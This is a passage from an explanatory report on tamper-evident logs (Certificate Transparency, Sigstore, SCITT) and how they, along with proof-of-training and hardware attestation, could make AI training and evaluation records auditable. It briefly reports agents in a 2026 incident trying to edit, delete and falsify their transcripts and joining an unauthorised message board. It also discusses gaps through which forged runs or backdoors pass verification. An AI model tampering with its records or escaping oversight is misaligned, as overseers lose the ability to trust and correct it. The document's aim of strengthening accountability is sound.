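MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency* rejects the change. MerkleMap, a monitoring service with a database of more than 18 billion certificates, calculates that storing 20 terabytes in Amazon's database service would cost $27,600 a year. A generous allowance for computing power would raise the total to $200,000, well short of seven figures. It also notes that Amazon's cloud business sponsors Let's Encrypt and sells the kind of file storage that static logs use.

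MerkleMap's other objections concern the design and how it spread:

- Readers can't ask a static log for a proof by giving an entry's hash.
- Chrome promoted the design through its market position, when a standards body such as the IETF could have reviewed it.
- Valsorda's software, Sunlight, accepts weak secret values, such as 32 blank characters, from which anyone could work out the log's signing key.

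Aas's announcement gives part of an answer on proofs. A static log's promise includes the entry's position, so anyone with the certificate and its promise can download the right files and construct the proof. Someone who has only a hash still can't look it up. MerkleMap reports that Valsorda called the problem with the keys "not a vulnerability". The problem arises only if an operator supplies a bad secret value, but MerkleMap is right that a damaged file could cause this without any visible sign.

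The dispute over costs is harder to settle. Aas attributes most of the expense to databases, including the large machines and fast disks needed to serve readers, but doesn't publish a breakdown. MerkleMap also claims that its RFC 6962 software has no merging delay, which suggests that operators could have fixed the delay without a new design. Ayer nevertheless favours storing logs as tiles, and estimates that this and two other recommendations would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures.

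Lower costs matter for honesty because they could allow more independent organisations to run logs. Ristić found that five organisations ran the logs that held most of the world's certificates: Cloudflare, DigiCert, Google, Let's Encrypt and Sectigo. Several of them also issue certificates. IPng and Valsorda's company have since started running static logs. However, a monitor that ignores static logs will miss any certificate that appears only in them, so MerkleMap's refusal to monitor them leaves its users with incomplete records.

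### Rekor and signed software

Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, uses a similar log called Rekor. It addresses the risk that someone steals a programmer's signing key and releases a malicious program under the programmer's name.

A programmer logs in with an existing account, such as an email address, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for only a few minutes, for the programmer's key. The programmer signs the software with that key, and Rekor records the signature, the certificate and the software's hash. Anyone who installs the software can check that the expected person signed it and that the signature is in the log. The programmer can also watch Rekor for signatures they did not make, as a bank watches for false certificates.

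This catches the misuse of a programmer's identity but not a malicious program the programmer signed deliberately. The refusal is also less uniform than in web browsers. Some installation tools check Rekor, but many people install software without checking any signature.

### SCITT and the dishonest issuer

The IETF has generalised the idea in an architecture called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), which it published in June 2026 as RFC 9943, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026). SCITT can handle almost any signed statement about a product, whereas Certificate Transparency handles one kind of document. The RFC's examples come from software and include test results, release approvals and lists of components.

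An "issuer" signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service, which checks the signature and applies its own admission rules. These rules must also be in the log, so an auditor can later check whether the service followed them. The service then adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt containing an inclusion proof. Anyone deciding whether to trust the statement (a "relying party") can verify the receipt without contacting the service.

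If a statement is too large or sensitive to send, the issuer can submit a hash of it instead. Birkholz and colleagues warn that patterns in the log may still reveal information, such as the order in which a company built and released its products.

According to the document, "Transparency does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable." A developer that registers a false test result will get a valid receipt, but it can't deny having made the claim when someone disproves it. A later correction can supersede the statement without erasing it, and other issuers can register statements that contradict it.

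An issuer may also register some statements and hold back others. Birkholz and colleagues advise relying parties to reject any statement without a receipt from a service they trust. This stops an issuer from using an unregistered statement, but it cannot reveal an unfavourable statement that the issuer never shows anyone. A statement's place in the log also does not prove when the issuer signed it, unless the service's rules guarantee this.

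SCITT requires that everyone with access to a log sees the same entries in the same order, but it leaves the method to each service. Reviewers should therefore ask which witnesses or other safeguards a service uses. If someone steals a service's signing key, SCITT allows the service to go back to an earlier version of its log and continue with a new key. A dishonest operator could falsely report a theft to remove recent entries, so reviewers should also keep their old receipts, which would be evidence of what had disappeared.

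### What AI records would lack

Certificates are meant to be public, whereas most of an AI developer's records are secret. Chromium's documentation says that Chrome does not support hiding any information in a publicly trusted certificate, because dishonest authorities could hide their certificates the same way. Under that rule, a developer could not put its training settings, dangerous test questions or internal approvals in a public log. The developer could log hashes instead, and witnesses could still prevent a split view because they never need to read the entries. But the public would see only the hashes and could not tell a false test result from a true one.

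AI records would also have few natural monitors. Millions of website owners have a reason to look for false certificates, and each can recognise one immediately. Only the people who ran or reviewed a safety test are likely to know whether its entry is correct, and most of them work for the developer. An outside evaluator could watch for entries about its own tests and object if the logged report differed from the one it delivered. Nobody outside the developer could check its internal tests in this way.

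Certificate authorities log their certificates because browsers reject those without the required promises of inclusion from logs. An AI model works equally well whether or not its developer logs its tests, so the developer would have no comparable reason to log an embarrassing result unless a regulator or customer made the model's release depend on doing so.

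## How could these techniques be applied to AI training and evaluation records?

An AI developer could combine hashes, signatures, timestamps and witnesses in a single log. For example, a developer might test its new model on 100 hacking tasks, having promised extra safeguards if the model completes 35 or more. It could keep a Merkle tree log of short entries, store the large files elsewhere, and send its tree heads to independent witnesses.

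### One hacking test, from plan to approval

| Step | What goes in the log | Who signs | What the reviewer checks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register the plan | Hash of the plan, which includes the limit of 35 | Head of the evaluation team | The plan matches its hash, and the public register holds only one plan for this test |
| Hash the model checkpoint | Hash of a list of every file in the model | The service that loads the model | The same hash appears in the training log and the release approval |
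| Fix the test code and settings | Hashes of the code, tasks and scoring program; the tools, safeguards and token budget | The engineer who runs the test | They match the plan |
| Append each transcript | Task and attempt numbers, times, and hash of the transcript | The recording service | Each transcript matches its hash, and all 100 tasks have one |
| Compute the score | The score and the entry numbers of the transcripts behind it | The scoring service | Scoring the same transcripts again gives the same result |
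| Sign the approval | Hash of the decision, and the entry numbers of the plan, checkpoint and score | Each person who approves, with their own key | The approval came after the score and concerns the same checkpoint |
| Send the tree head to witnesses | Nothing new, since the tree head covers the existing entries | The log's operator, then the witnesses | Enough witnesses signed, and each entry has a valid inclusion proof |

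The signatures help only if different people and machines hold the keys, because an administrator with all the keys could produce every entry in the table alone.

Hashing the checkpoint guards against a developer testing a weak version of its model and releasing a stronger one, which could happen even if every transcript were genuine. If the same hash appears in the training log, the test log and the approval, all three refer to the same files. Developers often compress or adjust a model before release, which changes the hash. The log then needs an entry linking the two versions, and the reviewer has to judge whether the test results still apply.

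Existing software collects most of the code and settings. Inspect, an open-source testing program from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), writes a log file for each evaluation. The file includes details of the dataset, the scoring method and the "git revision", according to UK AISI's *Log Viewer*. A git revision identifies one saved version of a code repository but doesn't cover changes an engineer hadn't saved there, so a hash of the code that ran is better evidence.

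Collecting these details does not protect them from later edits. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) describes a common format for testing AI agents, and states that reports in this format are unsigned and that anyone who handles one could edit it. Planned improvements include signing the report and hashing the test description, the agent's version and the model's identifiers. Another planned improvement is to store the expected answers as commitments, which the testing software could check but the agent's developers could not read.

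A developer that hashes test transcripts needs to account for retries and format conversions. UK AISI's *Log Files* explains that if a test crashes, Inspect can retry it in a new file that reuses the completed attempts, leaving the old file in place. The developer should log both files so that a reviewer can ask why the first run stopped. Inspect can also convert old logs to a compact format, which typically makes the logs of agent tests ten times smaller. The converted file describes the same events but has a different hash, so the developer must also keep the file it originally hashed.

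For several major providers, Inspect records the identifier that the model's server gave to each request. A reviewer could look for the same identifiers in the server's log, so a forger would have to alter that log as well as the transcript.

Scores sometimes need correcting. Suppose the scoring program reports 36 completed tasks, and an engineer finds a bug and corrects the score to 33, just below the limit. Inspect can store the engineer's name, the reason and the original score, but it stores them in a file that the engineer could overwrite with a version that shows 33 from the start. If witnesses have already signed a tree head covering the file that shows 36, nobody can hide the correction. The developer logs the corrected file as a new entry, and the reviewer can judge whether the bug was real.

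A reviewer can run a simple scoring program again to check the result. If an AI model did the grading, a second run may give different grades, so the developer should also log the grader's transcripts.

In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording human decisions in the same log as technical events. Their log has separate entries for approvals, waivers and attestations (formal statements that, for example, an evaluation was complete). Each entry gives the person responsible, the reasons, the scope of the decision and any conditions. The scope matters because a developer could later apply an approval of "the model" to any version of it.

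The developer should send a tree head to the witnesses at least three times: before the first task, after the last transcript and after the approval. If it sends only one at the end, it can revise any part of the test until then.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes similar checks for agencies that use AI to assess funding applications. The model runs in a secure enclave, and the hardware signs a statement identifying the model, instructions and scoring rubric it loaded. A reviewer checks that statement, the hash of the output and a trusted timestamp. The reviewer also compares the application that the model assessed with the original in the agency's submission system. Similarly, an outside evaluator that wrote the hacking tasks could compare its own copy of them with what the model received.

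### A training run from data to final checkpoint

Before a training run starts, the developer logs the hashes of the data manifest and the configuration, and the manager who authorises the run signs the entry. Ojewale and colleagues suggest recording the source, collection method and licence of each part of the data, and the rules for removing duplicates and unwanted material. The record should also include any waiver that allowed the use of a particular source.

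A reviewer who suspects that the training data contained the hacking tasks can hash each task file and look for the hash in the manifest. This finds only exact copies, so the reviewer needs the data itself to check for anything else.

The training system saves checkpoints at regular intervals and logs each one's step number, its hash and the previous checkpoint's hash. A reviewer can then trace the tested model back to the start of the training run.

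Large runs often crash, and restarts can break this line. Suppose a run fails at step 41,300. The engineers return to the checkpoint from step 40,000, remove a batch of data that seems to have caused the problem, and continue with different settings. The developer should log the failure, the hash of the restored checkpoint, the changes and the person who approved them. The log should also keep the records of the 1,300 abandoned steps. Without the restart entry, a reviewer would find two different checkpoints for some steps with no explanation.

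The reviewer can check that the saved checkpoints match their hashes, that each restart began from a logged checkpoint, and that the final checkpoint matches the model used in the hacking test. These checks don't show that the logged data and settings produced those checkpoints. The reviewer could test that only by re-running part of the training.

### Why the log holds hashes and storage holds the files

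A tamper-evident log that held model and evaluation files themselves, rather than their hashes, would be slow to copy and would expose the model and the dangerous test material to everyone who monitored it. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up about 140 gigabytes in a common format, while its hash takes up 32 bytes. Inspect's log files can reach several gigabytes each.

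But nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash. If the developer loses the transcripts, the log shows only that some file existed, and a reviewer can't tell whether it recorded 33 successes or 63. So the developer has to store the files for as long as anyone might need to check them, ideally under a retention lock.

Keeping all the data is practical for transcripts but expensive for checkpoints. A run that saved 140 gigabytes every hour for 90 days would produce about 300 terabytes, so developers delete most of their checkpoints. They should publish the rule for which ones to keep before the run starts. Otherwise, after an accident, a developer could delete a checkpoint that reflects badly on it and claim the deletion was routine.

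Hashing such large files takes time, and how much depends on when it happens. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) measured the time for a 140-gigabyte file on a cloud computer.

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Download without hashing | 2,220 seconds |
| Download and hash at the same time | 2,220 seconds |
| Download first, then hash | 3,407 seconds |

Hashing the file during the download added less than 0.1% to the time, because the processor could hash data faster than the disk could handle it. Reading the file a second time to hash it added 53%. The test used a fairly slow disk, and on faster equipment the processor might become the bottleneck. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) reports that an ordinary processor can need several minutes to hash a 100-gigabyte model. A company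 that checks dozens of versions a day could spend hours on hashing.

Developers could hash a model on the graphics processors (GPUs) that train it. The system in *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) can sign a checkpoint while it is still in the GPU's memory. It ran up to 269 times faster than the paper's CPU baseline for models and up to 180 times faster for datasets. Signing the checkpoint in memory also leaves no time for someone to alter the file between saving and hashing.

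Sentry can give each layer of a model its own hash. If a developer says that it retrained only the last few layers, a reviewer can check that the hashes of the others haven't changed. Sentry also offers a type of hash that suits datasets from several sources. For two datasets with no items in common, it has this property:

LtHash(A) + LtHash(B) = LtHash(A and B combined)

A developer can therefore add a new source to its training data, or subtract one, without hashing everything again.

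### A logger inside the developer's own code

Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library to show that developers could keep such a log without changing much of their software. Short pieces of code called emitters send an entry to the log whenever something important happens. One emitter plugs into a popular training program and records the start and end of training, each evaluation and each saved checkpoint. Another records hashes of requests and responses once people are using the model. Managers record approvals and waivers by answering questions in a command-line program.

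Every entry uses the same basic fields, including identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, so a reviewer can retrieve all the entries about one model in order. Software could also flag a deployment with no earlier approval. Organisations that can't share their logs could publish signed references to entries along with short summaries. A company that builds on another's model could then cite the original developer's training record without seeing it.

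The library is only a demonstration. Its entries are unsigned, and the paper describes its overhead as modest but reports no measurements. More basically, the emitter runs inside the developer's training script, so an engineer can remove the line that starts it or give it the wrong dataset name, and the log will preserve the omission or error.

### A training platform that makes the record

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this job instead of the developer. The system produces an "AI bill of materials", a signed list of what went into a model and what came out.

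The developer uploads a dataset, an initial model and settings such as the number of epochs (complete passes through the data), but cannot log in to the training machines or run its own code on them. The platform trains the model in a fixed sequence of steps, records the software environment, hashes all the inputs and outputs, and signs the resulting list with its own key. Anyone with the platform's public key can later verify the list and check a file against it.

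The team measured the time needed to make the record on a computer with a consumer graphics card.

| Epochs | Training time | Time to make the record |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.1 seconds | 0.39 seconds |
| 25 | 58.5 seconds | 0.39 seconds |
| 100 | 230.8 seconds | 0.38 seconds |

The platform makes the record after training ends, so the record doesn't take longer to make when training is longer. The test varied the length of training but not the size of the files. Making the record would take much longer for a 140-gigabyte model because the platform would have to hash it.

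In this design, the platform accepts only approved types of training, currently classification and prediction tasks in the TensorFlow software framework. If developers could run their own code, they could falsify the record from inside the platform. Leading AI developers constantly write new training code, so they could hardly work under this restriction. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that secure enclaves might eventually allow custom code.

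The reviewer also has to trust whoever runs the platform. A single key signs every record, and anyone who stole it could forge records. Vandendriessche and colleagues imagine a cloud service backed by a government consumer protection agency. If an AI company ran the same software in its own data centre, it would again be vouching for its own records.

### A record for every training example

*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) presents FG-Trac, which records whether each data item was for training or testing, when the model processed it and which version of the model was involved. FG-Trac periodically builds a Merkle tree of these records and puts the top hash on a blockchain, while the records stay in private storage.

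It also estimates how one training example, a, affected the model's performance on another example, b:

Influence of a on b = sum over checkpoints of [gradient for a] · [gradient for b]

A gradient is the direction in which an example would push the model's parameters. The dot means multiplying two gradients, which gives a positive number when they point the same way and a negative one when they conflict. In one test, a deer photograph's influence scores were about 9 to 12 on the deer photographs it helped most and about −1.6 on some pictures of frogs, cats and horses.

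FG-Trac barely affected the accuracy of the models in the tests, but its effect on speed varied.

| Training data | Time per epoch without FG-Trac | Time per epoch with FG-Trac | Size of the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 small photographs | 9.31 seconds | 9.47 seconds | 1.2 GB |
| Brain scans of 871 people | 0.53 seconds | 1.31 seconds | 1.1 GB |
| Brain scans of 582 people | 0.28 seconds | 0.83 seconds | 0.5 GB |

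For the photographs, this comes to about 200 bytes each time the model processed an image. At that rate, one pass through ten billion documents would produce roughly 2 terabytes of records, which a large developer could easily store. The influence scores would be much harder to produce, because the computation they require also grows with the size of the model.

With FG-Trac, a patient could find out whether a model had trained on their scan and check that nobody had since changed the record. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FG-Trac does not protect against an operator who deliberately bypasses it.

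### Signed model files

Developers can already sign finished models with free tools. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a signing program in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the program's format, which is a list of files and their hashes with one signature over the whole list. The signature is a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model.

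The list should cover everything that affects how the model behaves. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses the templates and code around a model. Developers often sign only the model's parameters and treat the rest as files that anyone may change. Signing the whole package and checking the signature whenever the model runs would prevent the attack.

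The program can also use Sigstore's public log, which works much the same way for models as for other software. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the log helps a company notice if a rogue employee releases a model in its name. The program's makers want training software to sign each model automatically when saving it, which would bring the signature much closer to the event it describes.

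A valid signature doesn't show that a model is the right one. Kliukovkin notes that an attacker who controls the storage could swap in an older model that has a genuine signature, or a different model from the same company. The person checking therefore has to know which name and version to expect. Kliukovkin also found that some publishers sign their models, but people who run the models still have to set up the checks by hand.

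### Where the capture point should sit

A signature or hash protects a record only after the capture point, where an event becomes a log entry. In a test of an AI agent, the developer could put the recorder in several places.

| Location of the recorder | What it can record | Who could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's workspace | Commands, files and results | The agent, and anyone who runs the test |
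| In the test software | Messages between the model and its tools | Anyone who runs the test, and an agent that breaks into that software |
| On the server that runs the model | Everything the model receives and writes | The server's administrators |
| In the operating system beneath the workspace | The programs that run and the files they change | The computer's administrators |

According to METR, the agents in OpenAI's July 2026 incident looked for ways to edit, delete and falsify their transcripts. A recorder inside their workspace would have been an obvious target, so the recorder should run on a separate machine that accepts new entries from the workspace but rejects requests to change or delete old ones.

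Moving the recorder further from the agent makes it safer from tampering but can leave out information. The model's server can record the command the model wrote, but not what the command did. The operating system can record which program ran, without the reasoning behind it. A developer that keeps both records can compare them, and would find a mismatch if an agent ran one command while its transcript showed another. Zhang's log for AI agents already records actions at the operating-system level.

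The same principle applies to models. Kliukovkin examined systems that approve a model before a computer downloads it, and found that for two of the four download methods, the approval software never handles the file, so the file could change after it is approved. In the hacking test, the service that loads the model should therefore hash the data while loading it rather than copy a hash from a form.

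### The gap between an event and its entry

Even a well-placed recorder may lose an entry if the computer crashes. Programs usually hand data to the operating system, which keeps it in temporary memory for a while before writing it to disk. If the logging program reports success before the entry reaches the disk, the test continues, and a power failure can then erase the entry.

Beshane argues that a logging system should indicate which kind of success it is reporting. Each signed receipt from the prototype shows whether the entry had reached the disk. A user who keeps the receipt can later demand the matching entry.

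Waiting for the disk increased the typical delay from 0.14 milliseconds to 16 milliseconds with four threads (parallel streams of requests). Because the prototype writes entries one at a time to keep them in order, adding threads raised the delay from about 4 milliseconds with one thread to 32 with eight, but hardly changed the total number of entries per second.

An AI agent usually takes seconds to choose its next command, so a delay of 16 milliseconds would hardly matter. The test software could save each command to disk before allowing it to run and save the result afterwards, so a command that crashed the machine would still be in the log. The limit on how many commands the prototype can log per second could matter more. About 1,200 agents took part in the unauthorised message board that METR investigated. If each issued a command every five seconds, they would generate 240 commands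 a second, about as many as the prototype could handle. A developer could raise this limit by writing several entries to disk together.

The prototype also stops completely if it fails to write an entry, because skipping the entry and continuing would leave a gap that a reviewer could not tell from a deletion. After a crash, it discards an unfinished last entry but will not open a log with damage anywhere else. Reopening and sorting 100,000 entries took about one second.

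### Keeping entries secret

Many of the log's most important entries are easy to guess. The result of the hacking test is a whole number from 0 to 100, and an approval may say only "yes" or "no". Hashing alone does not keep such entries confidential, as Beshane notes, so each entry needs its own long random number, called a salt. If the developer used one salt for the whole log, revealing a single entry would let people guess the others.

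FG-Trac's published design omits this step and replaces each person's identifier with a plain hash. If the identifiers are email addresses or patient numbers, anyone who obtains the records may be able to guess them.

Salts and inclusion proofs let the developer reveal one entry without exposing its neighbours. The same method can reveal part of an entry while hiding the rest. Suppose an entry for one hacking task contains the task, the commands, the token budget and the outcome. If the developer hashes each part with its own salt and combines the four hashes in a small Merkle tree, it can show a reviewer the budget and outcome while keeping the hacking technique secret.

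The reviewer should choose which entries to see, because a developer could pick the most flattering ones and still provide a valid proof for each. For the most sensitive material, the reviewer could read the full transcripts on the developer's premises and check them against hashes that witnesses already hold.

### Deleting personal data

A developer can largely avoid conflict between an append-only log and a person's right to data deletion by keeping personal data out of the log. Suppose a transcript contains a user's medical history, and the log contains only the transcript's salted hash. When the user asks for deletion, the developer erases the transcript and the salt. The hash stays in the log, so every other proof still works, but without the salt nobody can use the hash to test a guess about what the transcript said.

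The developer has to erase every copy of the salt, including any in its backups. If it gave the salt to a reviewer, the reviewer has to delete it too. Another method is to encrypt each file with its own key and destroy the key when someone asks for deletion. This also works for copies that the developer can't erase because they are under a retention lock.

Erasing the salt may also matter legally. Under EU law, information is personal data if someone could reasonably link it to a person, so a hash without a salt might still qualify.

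Log entries can contain personal data, such as the names of people who signed an approval. Ojewale and colleagues advise developers to record as little personal information as possible and to prefer descriptive data to full text. A developer could identify signatories by number in the log and keep the list of names in a separate file.

Each deletion should have its own log entry that gives the date, the reason and the person who authorised it. A reviewer can then tell an authorised deletion from a missing file, but can no longer check what the deleted file contained. A developer could delete an embarrassing transcript and falsely cite privacy as the reason. It would be safer to remove only the personal details and log the edited transcript as a new entry, ideally after an outsider has compared the two versions.

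### What leading developers have disclosed

No leading AI developer appears to have publicly described using tamper-evident storage for its own training logs, test transcripts or approvals. Some may use it internally, since cloud retention locks are easy to switch on, but outsiders can't rely on safeguards that developers haven't disclosed.

The closest public practice is signing released models. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the chip maker has signed every model it publishes in its online catalogue since March 2025. Employees of Google and NVIDIA helped write the OpenSSF standard. NVIDIA signs each model just before publication, so customers can confirm that they have received the model it released, but the signature does not cover any records from training or testing.

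## How can a reviewer tell whether an unaltered record is true?

A log preserves a false entry just as well as a true one. Suppose the model in the hacking test completes 41 of the 100 tasks, which should trigger the extra safeguards, but an engineer enters 33. The developer hashes the entry, witnesses countersign the tree head, and an authority timestamps it. Every later check will succeed because the entry has not changed since the day of the test.

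To catch a false entry, a reviewer needs evidence of what the computers did. The reviewer can rerun part of the computation, rely on a chip that signs a statement of the software it ran, or ask for a mathematical proof of the computation. These methods connect a result to a program and its inputs, but they don't show that the inputs were right. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* gives the example of a program that fetches a weather report, where a trusted computer can show which website the report came from but not whether the report is accurate.

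### Why reviewers can't simply repeat the training

A reviewer can't easily check a training record by repeating the run. Training usually starts from random numbers, so two runs that both follow the same procedure end with different parameters. Even from the same starting point, GPUs may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. The computing power required is another obstacle. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a government that repeated every training run would need as much of it as all the developers combined.

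Short stretches of training are much easier to check. A reviewer who reruns a few steps from a saved checkpoint, using the same data in the same order, will get almost the same parameters each time.

### Proof-of-Learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this into a method for settling disputes over stolen models. The real owner should be able to show the work of training the model, which a thief never did. During training, the owner saves a checkpoint every k steps and records the settings, which data items went into each step, and a hash or signature of those items. A verifier then does the following:

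1. Check that the starting parameters look random, or that they come from an earlier model with its own proof.
2. In each epoch, find the neighbouring checkpoints with the largest changes between them.
3. Load the earlier checkpoint of each pair and repeat the k steps with the recorded data.
4. Measure the distance between the resulting parameters, W′, and the recorded ones, W, and accept the segment if d(W′, W) ≤ δ.

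The tolerance, δ, allows for differences in hardware and software. If it is too small, the verifier will reject honest runs, and if it is too large, forged ones will pass. The verifier checks the largest changes because honest training tends to move in small steps and a shortcut is more likely to show up as a jump.

Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a record would take at least as much computation as training the model. Other researchers later constructed logs that pass the check using less computation than honest training, as Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) note in *SciCheck*. A record that passes is therefore weaker evidence than Jia and colleagues suggested.

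The method also assumes that the cheat is a thief who doesn't have the original run's checkpoints and wants to avoid the cost of training. But a developer that wants to hide some of its training data has already done the training, holds every checkpoint, and might be willing to spend more on the forgery than it spent on the run.

### Proof-of-training-data

Choi and colleagues designed a test to catch a developer whose record is false. The developer gives the reviewer the training data, code, settings and checkpoints, and the reviewer tests whether that data produced the model.

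Their main defence against a substituted dataset is to let the data determine its own order. The developer computes a starting number, or seed, for the run:

s = H(H(d(1)) || H(d(2)) || … || H(d(a)) || r)

Here d(1) to d(a) are the data items and r is a random number that the developer chooses. A public procedure turns the seed into the model's starting parameters and the order of the training data. Changing one character of one document changes the whole order. A developer that trained on one dataset therefore has no practical way to find a different dataset that fits the same checkpoints. The reviewer needs only the hashes of the items to recompute the seed, so a data manifest already in the log would be enough for this step.

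The other defence uses the fact that a model does unusually well, for a while, on text it has just trained on. Choi and colleagues measure this memorisation as follows:

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on item d

Loss measures the model's error, and W is the checkpoint under test. If the model trained on an item between two checkpoints, M should jump at the later one. With a 1% sample of the data, the new tests use about 1.3% as much computation as the original run.

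The team tried this on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. The tests detected a record that joined parts of two different runs, a record with invented checkpoints that blended two real ones, and runs that had skipped as little as 5% of the data in a segment.

Secret additions are harder to find because a reviewer cannot test for text they don't know about. When the team mixed 5% undeclared computer code into one segment, the memorisation test did not detect it. However, the parameters had moved suspiciously far in that segment, and repeating it revealed the discrepancy. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would go undetected. A backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, could also be missed. The method is better at confirming the bulk of a training set than at ruling out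 a small dangerous addition, which may matter more to a safety reviewer.

It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its data during the run, so nobody can fix the order beforehand. METR wants investigators to be able to trace this kind of training after an incident. For other training, the reviewer still needs hardware that can repeat parts of the run, and access to data and parameters that developers guard closely.

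### SciCheck

SciCheck, a system from November 2026, combines repeated segments with the kind of log described in earlier sections. Before training, the developer (in the paper, a scientist) posts a "blueprint" to a tamper-evident ledger, giving the dataset, the model's design, the settings and the procedure. At the end of each epoch, the developer hashes that epoch's checkpoints into a Merkle tree and posts the top hash. After the developer posts this hash, an unpredictable public value, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain, determines which segments the verifier will repeat. The developer can delete the other checkpoints, which reduces storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

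SciCheck also has a statistical "judge". The verifier trains a model under the same blueprint, records statistics about the gradients at every step, and looks for unusual patterns in the developer's statistics.

Nguyen and colleagues tested SciCheck on 2,700 training runs of three types of small neural network. It rejected every run in which they had reversed part of the gradients or corrupted part of the training data. It wrongly rejected 4.4% of the honest runs for one type of network and none for the other two. Most of its mistakes were on runs in which training stopped early and the rest of the record was faked.

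| Share of the run that was fake | Predicted chance of passing (at most) | Fake runs that SciCheck accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–47%, depending on the network |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | None |

The prediction comes from a formula. If a share s of the segments is fake and the verifier repeats k randomly chosen segments, the chance of missing every fake one is at most (1 − s)<sup>k</sup>. The tests used k = 10. To catch 95% of runs that are one-tenth fake, the verifier would need to repeat 29 segments.

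The highest acceptance rate was mostly due to chance in which segments the verifier drew. In one case, though, the verifier drew a segment in which the developer had computed only 35 of the 50 steps, and it still passed because the tolerance was loose. The verifier had set a loose tolerance because GPUs did not reproduce that type of network exactly.

The judge contributed little, because the fake records imitated genuine statistics and none of the statistical detectors did much better than chance at telling them from honest ones. Building the judge also required the verifier to train a full model, so checking a run took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as retraining the model, even though repeating the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. A reviewer of large models would probably do better to drop the judge and repeat more segments, though they would still need to do some honest training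 of their own to set the tolerance.

Nguyen and colleagues list several gaps in the design:

- **Early draws.** If the verifier reveals the chosen segments epoch by epoch, the developer can start faking once the last one has appeared. The verifier should wait until the developer has committed to the whole run.
- **One bad segment.** Someone who tampers with a single segment, perhaps to plant a backdoor, gets caught only if the verifier happens to draw it. In the tests, the chance was between 1.5% and 12%.
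- **A different model.** The protocol doesn't check that the segments form one continuous run ending in the submitted model. A developer could log one run and submit the product of another. Comparing the hash at the end of each segment with the hash at the start of the next would close this gap.

The team simulated the draws without building the ledger. The largest network it tested had about 500,000 parameters, while one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion. The sampling formula applies at any size, but the tests provide little evidence for how to set the tolerance for a run spread over thousands of GPUs.

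### Chips that sign what they ran

Hardware attestation avoids repeating the work. A chip signs a statement identifying the software on the machine, and a reviewer compares that statement with what the developer says it ran. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how this works in a secure enclave:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
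2. As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next before passing control to it.
3. The chip signs these hashes together with a random number from the reviewer, which shows that the statement is new.
4. The reviewer checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones. If the source code is public, the reviewer or someone they trust can build the same software and compute the expected hashes independently.

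Step 4 matters because a signed hash is of little use if the reviewer doesn't know what software it identifies. The enclave must also have remote login disabled, because otherwise an administrator could log in after the chip signs the statement and change the code.

*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, an attempt to apply attestation to training. AICert is a joint project of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, and the security startup Mithril Security. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in most servers. The TPM records hashes of the firmware and system files, then ties the training code and data to the finished parameters in a signed certificate. A developer that claims to have used dataset A can't show a genuine certificate for it if the machine loaded dataset B. The AIBoMGen platform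 produces a similar record, but its signature depends on a key that the platform's operator holds.

AICert is a proof of concept. It covers only fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and requires publicly available data and Microsoft's Azure cloud. No third party had audited it when Aguirre and Millet published their article. They write that a verifier could confirm that fine-tuning added no backdoors, but acknowledge that AICert doesn't yet detect poisoned data. The certificate can identify the dataset, but someone still has to examine the data for anything harmful.

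Secure hardware makes the chip maker the trusted third party, although Aguirre and Millet say it removes the need for one. Anyone who stole the manufacturer's certification keys could vouch for a chip that doesn't exist. The lowest layers of the chip's software are closed, so reviewers have to take the manufacturer's word for those too. AICert also relies on a virtual TPM, which its cloud provider, Microsoft, supplies as software, so its users have to trust Microsoft as well.

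Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would need the chip maker's help to defeat an enclave. This improves on trusting the developer alone, provided the companies are independent of each other and of the developer. But in the pilot where AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its hash. Some of the code that ran Gemini also stayed hidden, because replacing it with open-source software would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knew about the hidden code and accepted the arrangement, but a reviewer who suspected a developer of substituting a different model would want a verification service the developer didn't run.

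### Proving a computation without revealing it

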